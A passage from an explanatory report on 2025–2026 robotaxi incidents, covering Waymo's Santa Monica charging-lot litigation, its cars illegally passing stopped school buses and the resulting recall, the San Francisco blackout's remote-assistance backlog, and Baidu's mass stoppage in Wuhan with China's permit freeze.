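Bringing a claim can also be hard on the witnesses. In April 2026, at Waymo's request, the court issued subpoenas for the residents' messages, photographs and contacts with the city and advocacy groups. Nancy Taylor, who lives next to the lots, told The Samohi she had spent about 16 hours on her subpoena and felt she was "being treated like a criminal". Waymo had some reason to ask for the records, because many of the witnesses had belonged to a group chat called the "stacking committee". However, The Samohi found reliable evidence of stacking against only one witness.

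### The injunction and the stay

On 27 July 2026, Judge Bradley Phillips issued a preliminary injunction barring Waymo from operating the lots between 11 pm and 6 am until the trial. He accepted that Waymo had tried to reduce the noise, lights and traffic, but found that this had not removed the nuisance, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo Santa Monica charging lots banned from overnight operations*.

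California cities have an advantage at this stage. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, a 1983 decision of the state supreme court, a public body that seeks an injunction under its own ordinance must show a reasonable probability of winning. The court then presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, unless the defendant shows that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. In similar terms, Phillips found a reasonable probability that the city would win and that residents faced greater harm than Waymo, because the company could still offer rides at night with cars charged during the day. The City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026) summarises the ruling.

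Waymo appealed three days later, MyNewsLA's *Waymo Appeals Overnight Recharging Ban in Santa Monica* (2026) reported. It also asked Phillips to suspend the ban in the meantime, claiming that thousands of riders were already affected. He refused on 7 August. The request relied mainly on a marketing employee's statement, which he thought was probably hearsay, according to MyNewsLA's *Waymo Denied Stay of Injunction for Overnight Charging* (2026). This was surprisingly weak evidence, since Waymo must have detailed records of where its cars charge and how long riders wait.

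Waymo next asked the state Court of Appeal for a *writ of supersedeas*, an order that suspends a lower court's ruling during an appeal. The court granted a temporary stay by 14 August, before the city had filed its opposition. The overnight ban had lasted less than three weeks. The City of Santa Monica's *Court of Appeal temporarily stays Waymo injunction* (2026) notes that the court also asked both sides to propose a faster schedule for the appeal.

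In September, after reading the city's arguments, the court extended the stay, which suspends the injunction until the appeal ends. The order, as quoted in *Waymo Wins Appeal in Santa Monica Charging Facility Case* (Hall, 2026), doesn't decide whether Phillips was wrong to grant the injunction or whether the lots are a public nuisance, so Hall overstates the decision by writing that the court "overturned" the earlier ruling.

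Phillips's court had scheduled a conference for 23 October to review possible improvements at the lots. Neither the city nor the local press appears to have reported the outcome.

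## 2025–2026: robotaxis pass stopped school buses

Waymo designed its cars to avoid getting in the way of buses, and in the autumn of 2025 this led some of them to pass school buses that had stopped for children. A US school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign while children get on or off. On a two-lane road without a median, every state requires traffic from both directions to stop for the bus (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The rule protects the many children who have to cross the road.

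The first case to attract attention happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A driverless Waymo car halted at the side of a stopped school bus, then drove round the front of the bus, close to the children getting off, and down the road past the extended stop arm. A phone video spread widely, and NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the company's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so similar incidents had very probably happened before.

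NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reported Waymo's explanation that the bus had been blocking a driveway its car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign were not visible from there, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children. Those circumstances might excuse one car, but they could not explain the repeated violations that the school district in Austin, Texas, later found.

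### Why the cars set off again

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the fault. Waymo cars continually predict what other road users will do, and they have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software with a new prediction method, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. With this software, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

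The features for priority vehicles contributed, but they had been in the software before August without causing this behaviour. The new predictions triggered them at the wrong moment. A fault like this is easy to miss in testing, because the new predictions might be more accurate on average and the older features might still pass all their earlier tests.

The features were meant to help people such as San Francisco's firefighters and bus passengers, who had suffered for years from robotaxis that stopped and would not move. But a car that gets out of the way at a school bus endangers other bystanders. Waymo has changed the priorities so that staying stopped for a school bus with flashing lights now comes before clearing the way for anyone.

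This fault probably doesn't account for all the violations. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin's schools recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Even if all 12 citations came from Austin, Waymo did not attribute at least seven of the violations there to the fault. Atlanta's schools counted nine between May 2025 and January 2026, a period that begins months before the faulty release.

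The videos also suggest more than one cause. In some, NewsNation reported, the car stopped briefly and then drove round the bus, as the recall report describes. In others, it drove past the first of the bus's two stop arms and then braked abruptly beside the bus. In these cases the car seems to have detected the bus or its signals too late, which is a different problem from setting off again too early.

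### How Austin's schools found the pattern

The Atlanta incident prompted the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) to review its own footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. No bus driver had told the district about Waymo cars passing buses.

The district had plenty of footage because all 519 of its buses carry cameras, Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. When a vehicle seems to pass a stopped bus illegally, the camera system sends the video to its supplier, BusPatrol, whose staff discard clips that don't show an offence. The district's police then check the rest and mail a citation to the vehicle's registered owner. FOX 7 Austin described this process in *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

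The violations were easy to attribute because Waymo owns its cars, so every citation went to the same company, and the school district kept a video of each case. By the end of October, the district's police had 12 videos to compare. San Francisco's firefighters, by contrast, had needed to write a report by hand after each incident.

Even so, the cameras recorded violations for weeks before anyone noticed a pattern. Waymo's 20 citations were about 0.3% of the more than 6,700 that the district had sent to all drivers between August and early December, so someone had to think of sorting them by owner. Districts without such cameras might never find out about violations like these. The Los Angeles school district told Blad that it had no documented violations by driverless cars, which could mean that there were none or that nobody had recorded them.

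### The request to stop at school hours

On 29 October 2025 Austin ISD wrote to Waymo, asking it to pay $2,100 in outstanding fines and fix the problem at once. Waymo replied on 5 November that it had made "certain software updates". When the district wrote again on 20 November, it had counted 19 violations, an average of 1.5 a week, five of them after Waymo's reply. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

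Waymo began installing the new software on 5 November and finished on 17 November. All five violations happened by 14 November, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old version. The violations are therefore better evidence that the updates were slow than that they didn't work. The district thought they showed that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". It had read in a letter that the updates were in place, and couldn't have known from it that some cars might still be waiting for them.

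The school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school hours, and Waymo refused. On 1 December, two weeks after Waymo had finished updating the fleet, the district recorded the 20th violation. It repeated its request on 4 December. According to Community Impact, Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused again.

The request covered more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours, so complying would have been expensive. Yet Waymo restricted its service over two other faults in 2026. According to NHTSA, it limited where and when its cars could operate in bad weather because they could drive into standing water on faster roads, and it restricted freeway driving after finding that they might enter closed construction zones. In both cases it was still developing a permanent remedy, whereas in November 2025 it believed it had already installed one for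 the school bus fault. That belief was harder to defend after the violation on 1 December.

The district could not make Waymo comply, but it could send tickets, which cost $300 each according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). At 1.5 violations a week, the tickets came to $450 weekly.

### How a software recall works

NHTSA had more power. On 24 November, its director of defect investigations, Tanya Topka (2025), asked Waymo in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped driving at the times the district had asked it to, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall for the fix. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company announced it on 5 December and filed the report on 10 December.

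Under US law, a vehicle maker that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, notify the owners and repair the vehicles for free. The report states which vehicles have the defect, what causes it, when the maker learned of it and how the maker will fix it. If a maker refuses to act, NHTSA can investigate, hear the maker's side and order a recall, which it can enforce in court. Makers usually file a report before NHTSA orders a recall. Waymo's recall was formally voluntary, as the company said, but it came after NHTSA's director of investigations had asked about one.

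Waymo owned all 3,067 vehicles in this recall and had installed the new software 23 days before filing the report, so it had no owners to notify and no repairs left to make. In most recalls, the hard part is getting owners to bring in their cars. Netgear had a similar problem with its routers in 2003 and never solved it.

The recall therefore didn't change any cars, but it replaced the phrase "certain software updates" with a public account of the cause that included dates, and it gave NHTSA a specific remedy to check. The day after Waymo's board made its decision, the agency sent the company 12 numbered sets of questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) warns that failure to answer could cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series.

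A completed recall means that every affected vehicle has received the remedy, whether or not the remedy works or the defect was the only cause. Waymo's recall covered cars that moved off because their software classified them as being in the way. NHTSA asked about any car that passed a school bus with its stop arm out, for whatever reason, and about the part remote assistance played. NHTSA's definition is better for judging whether the problem is over, because a child crossing the road is in the same danger whatever made the car pass.

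### How many clean weeks would show that a fix works

The simplest test of the new software is to wait and see whether the violations stop. How long to wait depends on how often they happened before. Suppose violations occur independently of one another at an average rate of *r* per school week. Divide *t* weeks into *n* short intervals, so that each has a probability of about *rt*/*n* of containing a violation. The chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *rt*/*n*)ⁿ, and as the intervals get shorter this approaches

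$$P(\text{no violations in } t \text{ weeks}) = e^{-rt}$$

At Austin's rate of 1.5 passes a week, the probability of two weeks without a pass would be e⁻³, or about 5%, if the new software had done nothing. Most statisticians would treat two such weeks as fairly good evidence of some improvement. They are much weaker evidence of a complete fix, because a partial fix would also make such weeks more likely.

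| Clean school weeks | Probability if the fix did nothing | If it halved the rate | If it cut the rate by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 47% | 86% |
| 2 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 5% | 55% |
| 20 | practically zero | practically zero | 5% |

Ruling out a fix that leaves a tenth of the violations takes about 20 clean school weeks, more than half a school year.

Austin recorded no violations between 17 November and 1 December, shown as two clean weeks in the table, but that period included Thanksgiving on 27 November, and school buses don't run on holidays. If the schools closed for that whole week, only four school days remained after Waymo finished the update. At the old rate, there was about a 30% chance of no violations on those four days.

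By mid-January 2026 the district had recorded 24 violations, five of them since the update. On 19 December, for example, a Waymo car went through the opposing lane as a child was preparing to cross to a waiting bus. The old rate would have produced about eight violations in that time, allowing for a week off at Thanksgiving and two at Christmas. When eight are expected, five or fewer will occur by chance about one time in five. So the count could not establish that the update had made any difference, though it did show that the violations had not stopped. Changes in the number of Waymo cars in Austin could also have raised or lowered the count.

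In early December, the district also lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and together they tested two Waymo cars for four hours. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told Ekbatani. A test this small would probably miss a rare fault.

Examining the cause of each violation would be quicker than waiting for enough violations to count. NHTSA asked for video from at least 30 seconds before each violation to 30 seconds after, the car's planned path, its predictions about other road users, and an explanation of its decision. Engineers can use these to check whether a car with the new software still left because its software had determined that it was in the way. If it left for another reason, the remedy may have worked, and a second fault needs fixing.

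### A wrong answer from Michigan

One of the January violations had another cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, opened a case on the Austin violations on 23 January 2026. Its first detailed findings, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), concern the morning of 12 January.

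A school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street, which has two lanes each way and no barrier in the middle. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the next lane. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth driver went past. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, followed by the car behind it. Nobody was hurt.

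The November software could not have prevented this, because the car stopped correctly and then left on bad advice, not to get out of anyone's way. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), goes too far, since the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

"Human error" may also be an incomplete description, because the shared policy let one wrong answer from an assistant in another state overrule a car that had already stopped. If every car in the fleet follows the same rule, any car will pass a stopped bus when an assistant makes the same mistake. Better training would make wrong answers rarer. Waymo could also ask a second assistant before a car moves, or keep the car still while its own cameras detect flashing lights. Either of the last two changes would hold up traffic more often, which is the problem the features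 for priority vehicles were meant to reduce.

On 25 March a Waymo car passed another Austin school bus while children were boarding, and the NTSB added the case to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The NTSB intends to issue safety recommendations, but it cannot force Waymo to follow them.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

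When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had "12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers". Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* also quoted him as saying that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better". Waymo maintained that its November update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. In January, Peña said that the cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters every week and that none of the Austin violations had involved a collision.

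Waymo's overall record with pedestrians is strong evidence that its cars seldom hit people, but weaker evidence that they are safe around school buses. Crash statistics omit violations in which no child happened to step forward, and the law requires drivers to stop so that children don't have to depend on each driver seeing them in time. Waymo's cars could also have a 12-fold advantage across all roads and hours and still perform poorly in one rare situation.

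The most useful comparison would be between Waymo's cars and human drivers on the same streets, measured in violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the recall report gives no figures. NHTSA asked how many stopped school buses each Waymo car had encountered. The district's citations don't show whose rate is higher, because 0.3% of the violations would mean a lower rate than human drivers' if Waymo's cars made up 1% of the traffic around school buses, but a higher rate if they made up 0.1%.

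Human drivers set a low standard. A survey-based estimate puts their violations at 42 million a year nationwide, and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street had human drivers. But tickets change their behavior one driver at a time. Hafezizadeh said that illegal passes in Austin had fallen from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000 since BusPatrol's cameras arrived, and credited a decrease in repeat offenders. Waymo can correct all its cars together, so it is reasonable to expect it to improve faster.

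On 23 January, a Waymo car hit and slightly injured a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that according to its model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. NHTSA opened a separate investigation of the crash, which did not appear to involve a school bus.

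### NHTSA checks the remedy

On 6 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished installing the fix, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a *recall query*, a formal review of whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of the cars Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo reported the remedy complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

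Most of the incidents could fall after the fix even if the weekly rate had dropped sharply. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo replaced it, while the original investigation stayed open for nearly a year afterwards. People also look harder for a problem once it has been in the news. Bot Mutiny reports that NHTSA has the total number of incidents but treats it as confidential, so outsiders can't work out the rate.

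Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". If that is right, and Austin's school calendar was much the same as the year before, its cars had gone about 20 school weeks there without a citation. This would be very strong evidence, by the table above, that the rate had fallen, and fairly good evidence that it had fallen by at least 90%. It would not show which change was responsible, since Waymo had meanwhile updated its software and worked with the district on further tests. It also would not cover cities where school buses have no cameras to record violations.

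NHTSA will try to establish what caused the later incidents. If it finds the remedy inadequate, it can press Waymo for a new or wider recall. The NTSB's investigation was still open in November.

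## 2025–2026: whole fleets stop at once

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and stayed there. Many were waiting for remote assistance staff, who answered too late. Three weeks later, a wrong answer from remote assistance sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin.

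On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless cars run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan, probably because they had lost contact with the company's servers.

### Why the cars waited at dark traffic lights

Drivers in California must treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, stopping and then going in turn. Waymo's cars follow this rule too, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote assistance before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new.

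Remote assistants respond to requests from the car but don't steer it, and the car's software can accept or reject their advice, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). A message typically takes about 0.15 seconds to travel between a car and an assistant in the US, or 0.25 seconds if the assistant is abroad. The car also has to wait until an assistant is free to answer.

According to the power company, the main outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, with about 130,000 customers affected (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) wrote that its cars had no notable trouble at dark junctions for the first few hours and kept carrying passengers. At about 3 pm, it began calling some cars back because its own depots were losing power. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number.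 The assistants fell behind, and some cars stood waiting at junctions, adding to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Waymo did not explain why the surge came nearly four hours after the outage began. The sun had just set, which may have made the junctions harder for the cars to judge, but traffic had also been building all afternoon.

According to Waymo, the cars' requests got through, but there were too few people to answer them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that outside experts first suspected the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection. Some mobile networks did fail, so this may have contributed.

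### How the queue grows

Waymo hasn't published how many requests arrived or how quickly its staff answered them, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 800 cars are driving in the blackout, each asks a question every ten minutes on average, and the assistants can answer 40 questions a minute. At first, 80 questions arrive each minute and the assistants answer half of them, so the backlog grows by 40 every minute. If λ questions arrive and the assistants answer μ per minute, the backlog after *t* minutes is

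$$B(t) = (\lambda - \mu)\,t$$

and a new question has to wait *B*/μ minutes. After ten minutes, 400 cars would be waiting, and the next one to ask would wait ten minutes for its answer.

After half an hour the formula gives 1,200 waiting cars, which is more than the city has in this example. It goes wrong because a waiting car doesn't ask a second question. Let *N* be the number of cars and *a* the rate at which each moving car asks. Questions then arrive at a rate of *a*(*N* − *B*), and the backlog grows at

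$$\frac{dB}{dt} = a(N-B) - \mu$$

The backlog stops growing when this is zero, at *B** = *N* − μ/*a*, which is 800 − 40/0.1 = 400 cars here. If the backlog starts at zero, it approaches that level as *B*(*t*) = *B**(1 − e^(−*at*)).

| Minutes after the surge begins | Backlog by the simple formula | Backlog if waiting cars ask nothing new | Wait for the newest question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | about 157 | 4 minutes |
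| 10 | 400 | about 253 | 6 minutes |
| 30 | 1,200 | about 380 | 9½ minutes |
| 60 | 2,400 | about 399 | 10 minutes |

In the end, half the fleet is waiting at any moment. A typical car drives for ten minutes and then blocks a junction for another ten.

If only 300 cars followed the same policy, 30 questions would arrive each minute and the assistants would keep up, so no lasting backlog would form. This fits Waymo's statement that the confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages. As with the honking in Waymo's parking lot, a test with a few dozen cars would not reveal the problem.

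Many cars request help at once during a blackout, so hiring enough assistants for a blackout would leave most of them idle on ordinary days. This high correlation between requests is like a large ρ in the variance formula for a fleet's failures.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The 70 include the team that deals with emergency services and crashes. During the December blackout, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. If staffing was similar then, each assistant would have had up to 12 of those cars to look after, even if all the assistants had ignored every other city.

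### An ambulance delayed by 40 minutes

San Francisco's 911 dispatchers received 3,978 calls that day, about 40% more than average, though most had nothing to do with driverless cars. Between about 3 and 8 pm, the dispatchers also had to call Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times. These calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The figures come from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also describes three cases in which Waymo cars got in the way of the fire department.

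At 2:20 pm, a crew reached the substation fire that caused the blackout and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. They had to move it so that other crews could get in. An ambulance set out at 5:14 pm and came up behind a disabled Waymo car. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when someone would come, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 pm, firefighters set out for another fire. The first crew arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocking Grant Avenue stopped a second crew. The city had already sent driverless car companies two messages to avoid the area. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

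The car at the substation was already in the way more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog probably doesn't explain that case. It may help explain the other two, and it also made them harder to resolve. Waymo later told city officials that the surge had delayed answers on the hotline as well as to the cars, so the hotline was slowest when the cars were blocking the most streets.

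The city had seen a similar failure on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, and got no effective response until the mayor sent Waymo a text message. In December, Mayor Daniel Lurie called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to get its cars off the road immediately. Lurie said it complied. (California has since adopted a rule on how quickly operators must respond to emergency workers.)

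The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. Suspending service prevents new rides but doesn't free cars already stuck. Seven reports described Waymo cars blocking the city's buses and trams, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noticed in photographs that some of the robotaxis were also blocking one another. An assistant who answers the cars' requests in order may then give permission to move to a car that is blocked by another stopped car. To clear the street, staff would have to work out which car needs to move first, and a system that handles each car separately may not show them.

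### Did 1,500 cars stall?

SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. This can't be right if only 829 were in the area. The figure almost certainly comes from Waymo's count of *stoppage events*, and one car can have several in an evening. The state defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help.

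| Number | What it counts | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo cars that spent some time in the affected area, noon to 11 pm | Waymo |
| 1,593 | Stoppage events in that area and period | Waymo |
| More than 7,000 | Dark signals that Waymo cars crossed that day | Waymo |
| 63 | Cases in which someone had to retrieve a Waymo car by hand | SFCTA |
| 42 | Separate incidents reported to the city, 2 pm to midnight | SFMTA |

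The 829 cars averaged nearly two stoppages each, but Waymo hasn't disclosed how many different cars stalled. The 63 retrievals are 4% of the stoppages, which is consistent with Waymo's statement that over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

Waymo's 7,000 successful crossings are compatible with this many stops. If every stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been about one for every four or five crossings. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, so the true rate was lower. The successful crossings may also include cars that waited a quarter of an hour for an answer before crossing.

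The city's count of 42 reports is certainly too low, because its staff prioritized emergencies over paperwork, but it still far exceeds the six reports from the previous Saturday. SFMTA acknowledged that it could not always separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the blackout, which also jammed the streets.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that, at a conference with the state commission on 9 January, Waymo said stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Waymo claimed then that the stoppage data was confidential, but released the total three weeks later. The commission receives more detailed reports, but because Waymo claims confidentiality for them, the city can't see where each car stopped or for how long, and doesn't know whether the longest stops were near fire stations.

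### The update and the March hearing

Three days after the blackout, Waymo announced an update to its whole fleet. Waymo can now mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there take the outage into account at dark signals and request confirmation less often. In the example with 800 cars, halving the requests per car would reduce incoming requests to 40 a minute and remove the lasting backlog without any new staff.

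Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. On 20 December the service had kept running for almost an hour after the surge began. In the example, the backlog would have been close to its maximum by then.

The update may make the cars less safe, since the checks were meant to keep them from entering a junction when they shouldn't. Judging how much safety the cars lose without the checks would require knowing how often the assistants used to answer "no", which Waymo's accounts of the blackout don't include.

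City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing on 2 March 2026. The company apologised and said it had improved the training of its hotline staff and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. It agreed with the city that emergency workers were moving too many of its cars. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, said emergency workers were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles" (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

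According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic, its ratio of remote staff to cars, or when it would have more capacity. Waymo had published its worldwide staffing and fleet size two weeks earlier, but the average ratio calculated from those figures doesn't show how many assistants could help San Francisco during an emergency there. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Waymo and six other companies all refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help. Without the rates at which cars request help and staff answer, the city can't estimate how long the queue would be after an earthquake.

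Waymo had told the state commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the new rules needed to address. Philip Koopman, who had warned about blackouts before this one, thought a company that handled a power cut badly should have to prove it could handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that the supervisors weren't convinced Waymo's promises were enough.

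The update could only help with power cuts. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco. Some ran out of charge and had to wait for tow trucks, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

### At least 100 cars stop in Wuhan

Wuhan, in central China, is one of the main markets for Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go. At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, police there began receiving reports that Apollo Go cars were blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Police said nobody was hurt, although other vehicles ran into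 the back of some of the stopped cars.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes the account of Lu Guanggu, a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. The app still showed the trip as under way, and nobody answered Lu's calls to customer service. After about half an hour, a recorded message gave the cause as a "network issue". Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. The car pulled off the main carriageway only after the emergency call system responded. The journey of about 20 minutes took nearly two hours.

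Another passenger's car stopped after turning a corner, and its screen displayed a message promising help within five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached a person within seconds, and got out.

Lu's car could evidently still drive, since it moved out of the way once the emergency system responded. If so, it had stopped in a fast-moving lane because its policy specified no better action to take without help.

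The police finding of a "system failure" was preliminary and didn't specify which system had failed. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. By July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese technology commentary, stated as fact that losing the connection to the cloud had triggered the cars' "minimal-risk strategy" of stopping where they were.

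This is plausible, and it fits the message that Lu heard. Losing a server that all the cars depend on could stop them across the city, while a fault at one junction could not. But a faulty software update could look much the same from the street, and no official source has confirmed either explanation. Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish the results of its investigation. In September, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

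### China stops issuing permits

Chinese authorities responded much more strongly than California's. Baidu's service in Wuhan shut down, and in April the government stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars nationwide. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, begin new trials or expand to more cities, according to Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The report relied on unnamed sources, as did Bloomberg's later account of how the pause ended. The Edge Singapore reported that this was at least the second pause after an incident involving Baidu.

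The pause also held back Baidu's competitors, whose cars had not stopped in Wuhan. One reason to include them was that their cars might also have stopped in the road if they lost their connection. Regulators ordered a safety review of the whole industry and finished it in late June. They then gradually began issuing permits again, and one of the first went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

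Wuhan residents saw Baidu's cars on the road again from early July, some with safety drivers. By August, customers could order rides in some outer districts, though in one district no car came for a long time. Waymo, by contrast, had resumed most of its San Francisco service the day after the blackout.

China's government could stop an entire industry from growing, which San Francisco could not have done to even one company. But Californians know much more about what went wrong. Within six weeks of the blackout, the state commission had obtained a public account from Waymo with times, counts and a cause. Neither Baidu nor the Chinese government has published anything comparable, so people in Wuhan can't judge whether the cars now on their streets would stop the same way again.

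### What a car should do when nobody answers

If Zhu is right about Wuhan, the two stoppages need different fixes. More assistants would have shortened the queue in San Francisco but could not have reached cars without a connection. A backup network might have helped in Wuhan, but in San Francisco it would only have sent more questions to the same busy staff. Cruise's stoppages in 2022 and 2023 may have involved both problems. Cars that can move out of the way on their own would help with either problem.

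A driverless car that can't continue normally should reach what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars typically pull over if they can't communicate with an assistant in time. The office pointed out that this assumes a car can pull over without guidance.

Such a rule also needs the right trigger. A car that pulls over only when its connection fails won't pull over when the connection works but its question is 300th in the queue. A time limit on the answer would cover both situations, because it would apply whatever the cause of the delay.

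When the time runs out, what the car should do depends on what it asked. At a dark traffic light, it could follow the four-way-stop rule and cross carefully, as human drivers must. If it asked whether a school bus had its lights flashing, it should stay where it is, because moving could kill a child. On an elevated road, it should try to reach the hard shoulder or the next exit. Zhu thought the cars in Wuhan should have pulled over. This is good advice for a fast road with a hard shoulder, but a narrow street full of parked cars may have no free space, and hundreds of robotaxis would be looking for somewhere to stop at the same time.

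The number of waiting cars also matters, because each extra minute blocks far more people when 400 cars are waiting than when one is. The operator can see the whole queue, which a single car can't, and could instruct every car to send fewer questions or park before the backlog gets long. Waymo's new system for marking blackouts does part of this.

Some of Waymo's US staff can also prompt a stopped car to creep forward a short distance, at 2 miles an hour, to get out of a traffic lane. But in February 2026 the company told Markey that nobody had ever done this outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). That includes the night of the blackout. The method also needs a connection and a free member of staff.

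The draft of a new Chinese national standard, which officials completed in June, requires a self-driving car to find a reasonable course of action with its own systems if communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to 凤凰网科技. The final version specifies when a car must begin a minimal-risk strategy and how it must carry it out, according to *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026) by the state broadcaster 央视新闻. The government approved the standard on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Work on it began in 2025, before the Wuhan stoppage.

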